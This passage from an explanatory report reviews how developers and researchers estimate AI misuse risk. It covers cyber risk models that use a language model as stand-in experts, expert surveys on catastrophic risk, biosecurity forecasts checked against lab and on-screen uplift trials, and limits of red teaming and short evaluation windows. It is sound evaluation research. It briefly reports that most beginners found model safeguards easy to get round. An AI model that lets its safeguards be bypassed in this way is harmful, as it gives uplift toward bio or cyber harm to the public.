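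Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels. Every estimate required the four IDEA answers and reasons for them, so each expert gave 200 numbers. The experts did this twice. Between the two rounds, forecasters with strong track records questioned their reasoning in an online workshop. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The workload probably explains some of the refusals, since one model can take up to a month of part-time work.

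To calculate the total, a computer picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range of uncertainty, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Every expert has the same weight. Taking all the values from one expert at a time affects the result. Suppose one expert thinks that AI triples both the number of attackers and their chance of success, while another thinks it changes neither. The first expert's total would be nine times as high and the second's would be unchanged, so the average would be five times as high. Averaging each factor across the experts first would give 2 × 2, or four times, and would hide the first expert's ninefold estimate.

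The experts expected the total risk to rise steadily as models solved harder tasks. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the task. A minority of very bad outcomes pulled the average of the simulated totals above the range containing the middle half of the results.

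Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. Some did, but others were almost as confident when they disagreed with everyone else. Each expert's correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing it, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability. With only nine experts, slips like these can affect the result.

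### Language models as stand-in experts

Repeating this work for all nine kinds of attack would have required thousands of estimates, so for the other eight the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert looked for implausible answers.

The team compared the stand-ins' estimates for the ransomware attack with those made by people. The stand-ins' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying the factors made the gap in the total larger still, and the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the stand-ins'. The stand-ins also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because they were all the same model.

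Using the stand-ins' estimates, the team found that the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage from seven of the nine kinds of attack, with the largest increase for phishing. A model able to solve every task in both benchmarks would increase it further. In attacks on large infrastructure, according to the stand-ins, existing AI could give little help with sophisticated break-ins, but such a model would probably be able to help. No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine kinds of attack.

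In the other two cases, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. The stand-ins thought that AI tools could get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the fall probably came from the shape of their ranges. For quantities, the team calculated an average as

(lowest possible + 4 × most likely + highest possible) / 6

A baseline might have a lowest value of 5, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, giving an average of 14.2. If a stand-in keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to 8 to 12, the average drops to 10. The estimated risk falls by almost a third, although nobody has said that AI makes a typical attack less harmful.

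Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, for many reasons. The model leaves out defenders' use of AI and assumes that attackers get past every safeguard. Gangs don't publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet, so even the baseline is uncertain. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people), which phishing depends on. The method also can't handle a completely new type of attack, and it probably underestimates rare disasters.

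The team thinks that comparisons, such as which kind of attack AI helps most, are more reliable than the totals. That is plausible only if the stand-ins underestimate every kind of attack to about the same degree. The team could compare the stand-ins with humans on only one kind of attack.

The estimates also go out of date quickly. When the team ran its simulations, the best model had solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026 the figure was about 93%, according to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied SaferAI's method and rejected Cybench as a measure because it could no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

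### How errors multiply

A model with many factors looks more careful than a single guess, but it can turn modest errors into a large one. If five factors are each 1.5 times too high, the product is too high by

1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6

None of the five errors would look alarming, since an expert who estimates 30 groups when there are 20 has done fairly well. Independent errors also partly cancel out. If three factors were 1.5 times too high and two were too low by the same ratio, the product would be only 1.5 times too high.

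In SaferAI's model, every estimate depends on a judgement about what solving a benchmark task implies for real attacks. If the experts all overestimate how much it implies, they will probably overestimate most of the factors at once. The simulation can't correct this shared error, because it includes only the uncertainty that the experts report.

Developers can reduce the problem by checking the total independently. If a model predicts 5,000 successful attacks on small British firms each year and insurers know of a few hundred, at least one factor is probably wrong. Developers could also ask a second group of experts to estimate the total directly, without seeing the factors, and investigate any large difference.

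### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

SaferAI had a few experts work on one attack in great detail, whereas Saeri and colleagues asked 272 people from 37 countries about 24 broad kinds of risk, from privacy violations to weapons. They recruited through direct invitations, recommendations from participants, a public form and professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited through the first two channels, 163 completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. They rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk varied from 34 to 163.

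Experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections, and once assuming that they would take practical, affordable measures. In later rounds, they saw other experts' reasons and charts of the group's answers. About four-fifths of the experts completed all three rounds.

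These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks that experts rated most severe overall:

| Risk | No new protections (95% interval) | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
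| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

Without new protections, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Even with practical measures, none fell below 5%.

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who don't. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do, a pattern also seen in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys.

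Experts can also interpret the definition of catastrophe differently. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs around $500 billion a year. If AI increased that by 4%, the extra cost would reach $100 billion in five years. An expert who counted this cumulative cost towards the threshold might consider a catastrophe quite likely, while one who pictured a single $100 billion attack would not. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the same threshold.

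The developer of a single model will find the list most useful for checking its risk register. If Heron's developer has interviewed virologists and fraud investigators but nobody who studies false information, the survey is a good reason to interview someone who does. The experts' comments may also suggest threat models. Most of the experts assigned the main responsibility for reducing these risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, so the developer can't easily argue that this is its customers' responsibility.

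But the developer shouldn't give much weight to the order. The five risks in the table are practically tied, with average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The order also depends on the question. Excessive reliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when experts named the three risks that concerned them most.

The developer also can't use 21% as the risk that Heron will cause a catastrophe through weapons or cyberattacks. That figure covers every AI system in the world over five years, and it combines the risks from state weapons programmes and lone criminals. It doesn't show how much risk Heron would add, or whether a particular filter would help. Some of the risks, such as competition between developers, are not properties of a model, so no test of Heron could measure them. To learn about Heron, the developer needs something closer to SaferAI's approach, with a specific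 attacker and results from tests of the model.

### Why cyber estimates have firmer ground than biological ones

Cybersecurity experts can base their estimates on a large number of real crimes. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues treat these figures as a minimum, since many victims never report a crime and the FBI doesn't cover the whole world. They estimate worldwide damage at $500 billion, based on surveys of victims and spending on security. Their 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion is wide but still excludes many possible values.

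Cyber experts also have tests that resemble the real task. In one, an AI model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No model completed it before 2026. Then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in six. Ten attempts are still too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%.

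Anterola and colleagues use such evidence to calculate that giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to expected damage. They chose many of the inputs themselves and call the result illustrative. Still, they find that the figure stays above $1 billion, their benchmark for unacceptable harm, across the whole range of estimates for existing cybercrime. A decision that depends only on whether the damage exceeds $1 billion can therefore be right even if the estimate is far off, though it still depends on the chosen inputs and on leaving out AI's help to defenders.

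When they apply the same method to biology, they decline to give a number. Most existing tests measure whether a model can supply information, which helps mainly in the early stages of an attack. The later stages depend more on physical work and practical skill, and no generally accepted tests measure how much AI helps with them. Because an attacker has to complete every stage, even a lot of help with planning may hardly change the total risk if the laboratory work remains very difficult, though it may change it a lot if that work is easier than experts believe.

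The rarity of biological attacks sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. In the bioterrorism model described earlier, Righetti estimated that AI could raise the yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. The probability of going 50 years without such an epidemic is 93% if the yearly chance is 0.15%, and 61% if it is 1%. Nobody could tell from 50 years without one which estimate was right, although one risk is almost seven times the other. In cybersecurity, a sevenfold rise in successful attacks would probably show up in insurers' claims within a year.

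Righetti published numbers with very wide ranges, while Anterola and colleagues published none. Both choices are defensible because they had different aims. Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum standard that auditors could apply to every company, and a figure that might be wrong by a factor of a hundred would be a poor basis for one. A developer deciding whether to spend its next million dollars on screening biology questions or blocking copied voices can't wait for better data, so a rough estimate with stated reasons is more useful than none.

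## How accurate have expert predictions been?

Researchers can now check a few expert predictions about AI risk against what happened. Most of these predictions concern biology, and in them experts underestimated some of the models' abilities and overestimated others. They expected AI models to take years longer than they did to pass a hard virology test, but they also expected the models of 2025 to help beginners in a laboratory much more than they did. Predictions about who will use a model to cause harm, and how often, are much harder to check than these predictions about ability.

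### The virology test that models passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who had done very well in tournaments on predicting world events. It published the results in 2025 in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 of them knew both biosecurity and laboratory work.

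The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The institute then described 13 things that AI models might be able to do by early 2026, and asked how each would change the estimate. Several raised the median to about 1.5%, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories.

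*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the median respondent thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030. The institute then checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A second ability on the list, answering long questions about creating biological threats, had probably arrived too.

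A developer that relied on this survey to plan stronger safeguards for 2030 would have introduced them about five years too late. It could have avoided this mistake by running the test on its latest model.

The risk of an epidemic did not necessarily rise fivefold in April 2025. The experts were estimating the risk in a future that most of them thought was years away. Someone who believes that only an extraordinary model could beat a team of virologists will probably assume that such a model would be extraordinary at everything else too, and will estimate the risk on that basis. If a model passes the test but is still poor at guiding a beginner through an experiment, the reason for the high estimate no longer applies.

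A later survey by the same institute supports this reading. Some months after o3 had matched the virologists, 77 forecasters estimated the risk for 2028, and their median was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panel was different and its question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. Still, if the earlier panel's 1.5% had been a good guide, the later forecasters would probably have started from a much higher figure.

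### What a score of 22% means

Virologists wrote and reviewed the test's 279 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with an AI model called Beam, says that the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material and that 172 of them include images. The test therefore measures knowledge that would be useful to an attacker, but not whether a model could help someone carry out an attack from beginning to end.

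*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with experts in which each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They scored 22.2% on average. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the virologists' own specialities.

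An average of 22% looks terrible for experts, but the marking is very strict. Suppose that a question has five statements and that a virologist judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. Her chance of getting the whole question right is

*q*⁵

An expert who is right about 74% of the statements would score 22%, and one who is right about 85% would score 44%. A model that scores twice as high as the experts may therefore be only moderately better at judging individual statements.

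The questions also contain some of the expertise needed to answer them. A virologist who describes a failed experiment for a test has already decided which details matter and put them in the right terms. A beginner may not notice that the cells in a dish are dying, let alone mention the detail that would explain it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site tested whether language models could help beginners with real laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

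The participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included things they didn't need. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

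The main question was how many people would complete three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence:

- keeping human cells alive and growing through three rounds of transfer to fresh dishes
- assembling two given pieces of circular DNA
- using cells to produce a virus, in this case one that researchers use in gene therapy

Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to show which group did better, and success was so rare that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

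Hong and colleagues therefore made another estimate after seeing the data, combining results from all the tasks. They estimate that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful, but the estimated probability of some improvement is about 85%.

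The detailed results also suggest that the models helped modestly. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them a larger share of the language-model group completed the step. In the cell task, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The models were much less useful for assembling DNA, because they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, those with language models found them less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without them had become more convinced that such help would have been useful.

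In the bioterrorism model described earlier, Righetti, who is also a senior author of this trial, asked what would follow if AI raised graduates' success in a virology procedure by ten percentage points. A rough calculation from the trial's nine successes puts the largest plausible improvement at about seven points, so the models of mid-2025 probably raised these beginners' success by less than ten points over eight weeks. However, Righetti had a harder procedure and a longer trial in mind, and developers have since released much stronger models.

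### Who predicted the result best?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the actual results. The table also shows the figures Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

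| Who made the prediction | Success with the internet only | Success with language models too |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| *Actual result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts lay between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Nearly everyone overestimated how well the beginners would do, and the virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, were the furthest off. Perhaps they were thinking of students they had taught, who, unlike the beginners, had a teacher. Of the 15 most accurate forecasters overall, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist.

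It would be rash to drop the virologists from the panel. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, although the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the random resamplings that Parry and colleagues ran. The ranking also depends on the measure, and the virologists did well on uplift, which developers care about most. Their medians imply that language models multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for these three tasks, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Comparing medians in this way is crude, however, and the match may be luck.

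The planners chose a sample large enough to detect the big effect they mistakenly expected. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The planners also underestimated participants on one task. They expected keeping cells alive to be hard to learn without a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it.

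Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results, saw each other's predictions and answered again. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. This small response to a surprising result is reasonable if the forecasters thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles.

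The forecasters had also estimated the risk if a future trial found much more uplift. If 25% of people succeeded in the laboratory with language models and only 5% without, their median estimate would roughly double, to 0.7%. If half of the people with language models succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

The median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was that 7% of the language-model group would succeed, rising to 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, that range is equivalent to about one person, and chance alone could easily change the result by more. Many forecasters seem to have taken the 2025 figure and added a little. If models have improved at practical guidance as quickly as they did on the virology test, these forecasts will be too low.

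### The same models, on a screen

Zhang and colleagues gave beginners models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and found a much larger effect on tasks that required only a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions about biology over two months, with and without language models. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks and had up to 13 hours for some of them.

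Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues call this a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is the better figure to compare with the laboratory trial's 1.42. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for the experts. With models, they also beat the experts on a similar test about human pathogens, but not on one about molecular biology.

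The two studies used models of the same generation, so the models' age can't explain the gap between the results. Part of the explanation is surely that Zhang's study involved no physical laboratory work. Zhang's beginners may also have been helped by being able to paste in a problem that an expert had already described, whereas people in the laboratory had to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues also suggest that beginners can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Beginners had the same trouble in Zhang's on-screen study, where the models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them. On the molecular-biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, and the beginners with models scored 25%.

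The models gave no advantage on only one benchmark, a long virology design problem. Everyone working on it had received the key scientific paper at the start, and the group without models scored slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues think the paper removed the need to search the literature, a task with which the models could normally help. However, this part of the study had other faults, including some refusals by the models and a missing section in the instructions.

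These results help explain the experts' two errors. The experts were slow to see that models would outscore virologists on written questions, and when they predicted the outcome of the laboratory trial, many probably gave those scores too much weight. A developer with only benchmark results should therefore be careful about using them to estimate what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

The experts in the first survey estimated that if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly risk would rise to 1.25%, but would fall back to 0.4% if AI companies prevented people from getting round safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In Zhang's study, however, 89.6% of the beginners who used models gave no sign that they had found the safeguards difficult to overcome. The 0.4% estimate may still be right, but it applies to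 safeguards that work better than those did.

### Predicting what propagandists will do

Even a perfect forecast of what a model can do would not show how people will use it. In October 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown invited 30 experts to a two-day workshop on influence operations, which are covert or deceptive attempts to change what a group of people thinks. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) drew on the discussion to describe how language models might change such operations, and noted that not all the participants agreed with the paper.

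| Part of the campaign | What language models might change |
|---|---|
| The people behind it | More propagandists, of more kinds, because text costs less to produce; a larger role for firms that sell propaganda |
| Their methods | Bigger campaigns; cheaper versions of existing tactics, such as testing messages on several platforms; new tactics, such as chatbots that talk to one target at a time |
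| The content | More convincing messages from people who don't know the target's language or culture; less copied text, which makes campaigns harder to discover |

The technical forecasts behind this list have held up well. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to become easier to use, more reliable and cheaper for a given quality of text, and all three have happened. One question they left open was when the public would get simple tools for generating text, and OpenAI had already released ChatGPT when their report appeared in January 2023.

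The forecasts about people are harder to score. The prediction of "more propagandists" comes true if one new group starts work. Goldstein and colleagues had high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, but that claim has no date or quantity.

The last prediction in the table is especially hard to check by counting cases. If language models help propagandists avoid discovery, investigators may find few campaigns either because few exist or because the rest are well hidden. The campaigns they do find will tend to come from careless users. A developer can search the logs of its own service, but it has no logs from people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

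OpenAI correctly predicted that GPT-2 could write credible news stories, but it may have misjudged how people would use the model. The people OpenAI saw discussing misuse soon lost interest. The company may instead have been wrong only about when misuse would happen. Its original forecast gave no date, so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

People can also misuse a poor model. Goldstein and colleagues mention a low-quality fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender, which circulated on social media. Whoever made it had a strong motive and an obvious moment to use it. The London experts who in 2020 ranked fake audio and video as the most worrying AI-enabled crime were right about the technology in this case, but one video is little evidence for the rest of their ranking.

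Goldstein and colleagues list four things a propagandist needs: a language model that writes realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that believes it. Better models help most with the first. A panel that correctly assesses how well a model writes may still overestimate the danger because it misjudges how easily propagandists can spread the text through fake accounts. Similarly, a bioterrorism panel that correctly assesses a model's knowledge of viruses may overestimate how many people want to release one.

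Errors about a model are also much easier to correct than errors about how people will use it. A developer can retest a model in an afternoon, but it has to catch some propagandists to find out what they are doing. Besides, people react to warnings. Suppose a panel predicts a wave of AI propaganda and social networks improve their detection in response. If the wave never comes, the panel will look wrong, even if its warning is what prevented the wave.

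A workshop could make its forecasts easier to check by asking participants for numbers and dates. In 2021, for example, it could have asked what share of the campaigns that Facebook removed in 2024 would rely mainly on AI-written posts, and whether those campaigns would reach more people than the others. Some answers would have proved clearly wrong by now, and the next workshop could have learned from them.

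### Why nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe

Experts disagreed about biological attacks long before language models could answer questions about viruses. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) points out that judging the security risks of biological research requires estimating how likely bioweapons are to threaten the country, and calls such assessments "fraught with uncertainty".

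The periods covered by some earlier forecasts have ended. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, an American government commission predicted in 2008 that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. No terrorist killed large numbers of people with a biological or nuclear weapon in those years.

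That seems to count only slightly against the forecasters. "More likely than not" could mean 95% or 51%, and someone who meant 51% would expect to be wrong almost half the time. The result also depends on what counts as a chemical attack. Insurgents in Iraq blew up several trucks carrying chlorine in 2007. If these count, the experts surveyed in 2005 were right, though their forecast was close to even odds.

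Forecasts of large epidemics involve much smaller probabilities, so years without one are weak evidence, as they were for Righetti's two estimates. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. These answers differ by a factor of at least 200. Suppose that one forecaster says 0.005% every year and another says 1%. After *n* years without an outbreak, the evidence favours the lower forecast by a factor of

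(0.99995 / 0.99)ⁿ

Ten years without an outbreak would favour the lower forecast by only about 1.1 to 1, and it would take about 300 such years to reach 20 to 1. But a single outbreak would favour the higher forecast by 200 to 1. Righetti notes that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, made a similar point that comparing predictions of rare events with the past does little to support them.

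Under ordinary scoring rules, forecasters who wrongly dismiss a risk can get the best scores for years. The Brier score, a common one, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so in any year without an epidemic, the best score goes to whoever gave it a probability of zero.

Even an actual epidemic might not show whether a forecast was correct. Parry and colleagues counted outbreaks as human-caused whether someone released the pathogen deliberately or by accident. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, so a forecast of a human-caused epidemic in 2019 still couldn't be scored.

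Experts and superforecasters agree much more closely on risks with a long historical record. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters. The two groups came closest on catastrophes caused by natural pathogens, which superforecasters put at 1% and biorisk experts at 0.85%. The experts generally gave higher figures for the other biological risks. Both groups had many natural epidemics to study, but there is no comparable record of engineered ones.

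The best available substitute is to test forecasters on related questions that can be answered sooner, such as the results of a laboratory trial, and then see what the most accurate ones think about catastrophe. When Parry and colleagues did this, the 15 forecasters who did best on the trial put the outbreak risk for 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, and lowered it to 0.10% after they learned the results. But the middle half of their first estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a seventyfold range. These forecasters were about equally good at predicting what beginners would achieve in a laboratory, so their disagreement probably has more to do with things the trial did not measure, such as how many people would try to start an epidemic and how often the police would catch them first.

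## Why do experts and testers miss risks?

Testers can miss a danger completely, and hiring more of them won't help much if the developer chooses them all in the same way, gives them too little time or shows them the wrong version of the model.

### Whom the developer invites

More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, which looked for people with research or work experience in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. When it released the model in 2023, OpenAI admitted that choosing testers this way probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about. The testers also tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries, which OpenAI thought had probably influenced how they probed the model's handling of politics and values.

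Recruiting in this way can become circular. Researchers write about a risk, so the developer invites them. They find examples of it, which gives others a reason to write about it. If nobody has published on a risk, the developer doesn't know whom to invite. In Heron's case, a hospital clerk would quickly see why a model that confuses two patients is dangerous, but the developer is unlikely to find her because she has no publications and no friends at AI companies.

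A larger panel from the same network will mostly produce more reports about the same risks. Including speakers of more languages helps, as it did with GPT-4o, but a Swahili-speaking AI researcher may still worry about much the same things as an English-speaking one. It is better to reserve some places for people whom a failure would affect, and to use complaints about earlier models to choose them. If many complaints about Heron's predecessor came from people using it to deal with a landlord, the developer should invite a housing adviser next time.

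### What a specialist no longer notices

Someone who has done a job for 20 years can easily forget which parts were hard to learn. This may be one reason virologists expected too many beginners to succeed in the laboratory trial described earlier. Specialists also describe a problem to a model more clearly than beginners would, so their tests can overstate how much it would help beginners. But a virologist who asks Heron only advanced questions can understate the help, because they never see how well it explains the simple step at which most beginners give up.

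The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests taking prompts directly from recorded conversations between inexperienced people and AI systems. The institute also has experts probe models in two ways. An expert may check whether the model can help with fixed steps, such as those of a particular crime, or she may start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how much the model can help her achieve it. The second approach is more likely to reveal a route that no specialist would have chosen.

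An offender may also judge a plan by different standards from the person testing the model. Suppose an expert asks Heron for a telephone scam and judges that it would work on one call in 20. She might reasonably call it a bad plan. A thief who can make 200 calls would expect ten successes, and the 190 failures would do him very little harm. The same odds would be terrible for an attack that the police would notice after one failed attempt. The threat model should therefore state how many attempts the offender can make and how much a failure would harm him, and whoever rates the plan should know both.

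### Knowledge that experts cannot share

Some of the people best qualified to test a model for weapons risks work for governments, and the law forbids them to share much of what they know. A nuclear weapons scientist may recognise that an answer is alarming but be unable to tell the developer why. She may not even be able to write the test question, because it could reveal which problem matters. The AI Security Institute says that detailed threat models often require highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods, which is one reason for government bodies to test AI models themselves.

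Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, offers a partial answer. The agency began assessing Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024. The two organisations then developed a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. The agency supplied warning signs in a form it could share with Anthropic's engineers, who built the classifier around them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had sorted about 96% of conversations correctly in preliminary tests.

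This division of labour is useful because the engineers can use a warning sign without learning the secret behind it. But outsiders can't check whether the list of signs is complete, and a preliminary test doesn't show how well the classifier works when someone disguises their questions. The arrangement would also be harder to copy in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is spread across universities, companies and published papers.

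Evaluators outside government have a milder version of the problem, because they may find something too dangerous to publish. SecureBio withholds such details, sometimes after consulting academics and governments, but tells readers whether the omission affects its conclusions. It does not let developers remove results just because they are unfavourable. Readers know that something is missing, but they still have to trust SecureBio.

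### A few days with an unfinished model

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety tests (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, and that sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. A tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* thought the company should become more cautious as its models improved.

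When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. Written rules about which risks to test offer some protection, but they don't help if testers have only one week to do a thorough test that takes three.

Outside evaluators were still short of time in 2026. SecureBio had two unfinished versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days in April. For GPT-6 Astra, it agreed to five working days and reduced the scope of its assessment, but then received only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model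 before release.

The AI Security Institute's estimates show roughly what work can be done in such a period. The institute sorts its work into three tiers and starts the next tier if the results of one are worrying.

| Tier | What the testers do | How long the tests take |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
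| Standard | Work by hand to bring out more of the model's ability, develop new attacks and do some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Carry out full expert red teaming and sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks |

By these estimates, four working days are enough only for the light tier, and the institute thinks nobody should draw strong conclusions from that tier. The estimates date from before February 2025, and testers may well work faster now, but the time experts such as virologists need to read and think limits how much faster they can work.

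Even with more time, the outside experts who tested GPT-4 could have missed faults introduced by later changes. They used early versions of the model and versions with unfinished safeguards, while OpenAI's own staff tested the release version on 10 March 2023, four days before the public got it. Products also change after release. If Heron's developer adds web search in the spring, the winter's tests won't show how Heron handles a malicious web page.

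Developers can reduce this problem by starting the slow expert work on an early version, then rerunning the experts' most revealing prompts on the final one. They should also decide in advance which changes will require the experts to test again. The AI Security Institute suggests retesting after major updates, such as new tools or the ability to handle longer documents, and when outsiders discover better ways to use a model. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the public release and another without safeguards, and it reports publicly if its access was insufficient.

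OpenAI announced a more ambitious remedy in November 2026, inviting staff from four outside organisations to become "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models and training processes. Assessors who work inside a company could follow a model through its development instead of first seeing it in the last week before release. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale. She values interviews with employees because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing, but only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

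Some insiders think the schedule is the problem. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned and then wrote that the company was sprinting between releases without taking enough care, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Short schedules matter less if it does this whenever testers ask for more time, but SecureBio's four days with Astra give little reason to think it does.

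### When the model knows more than the tester

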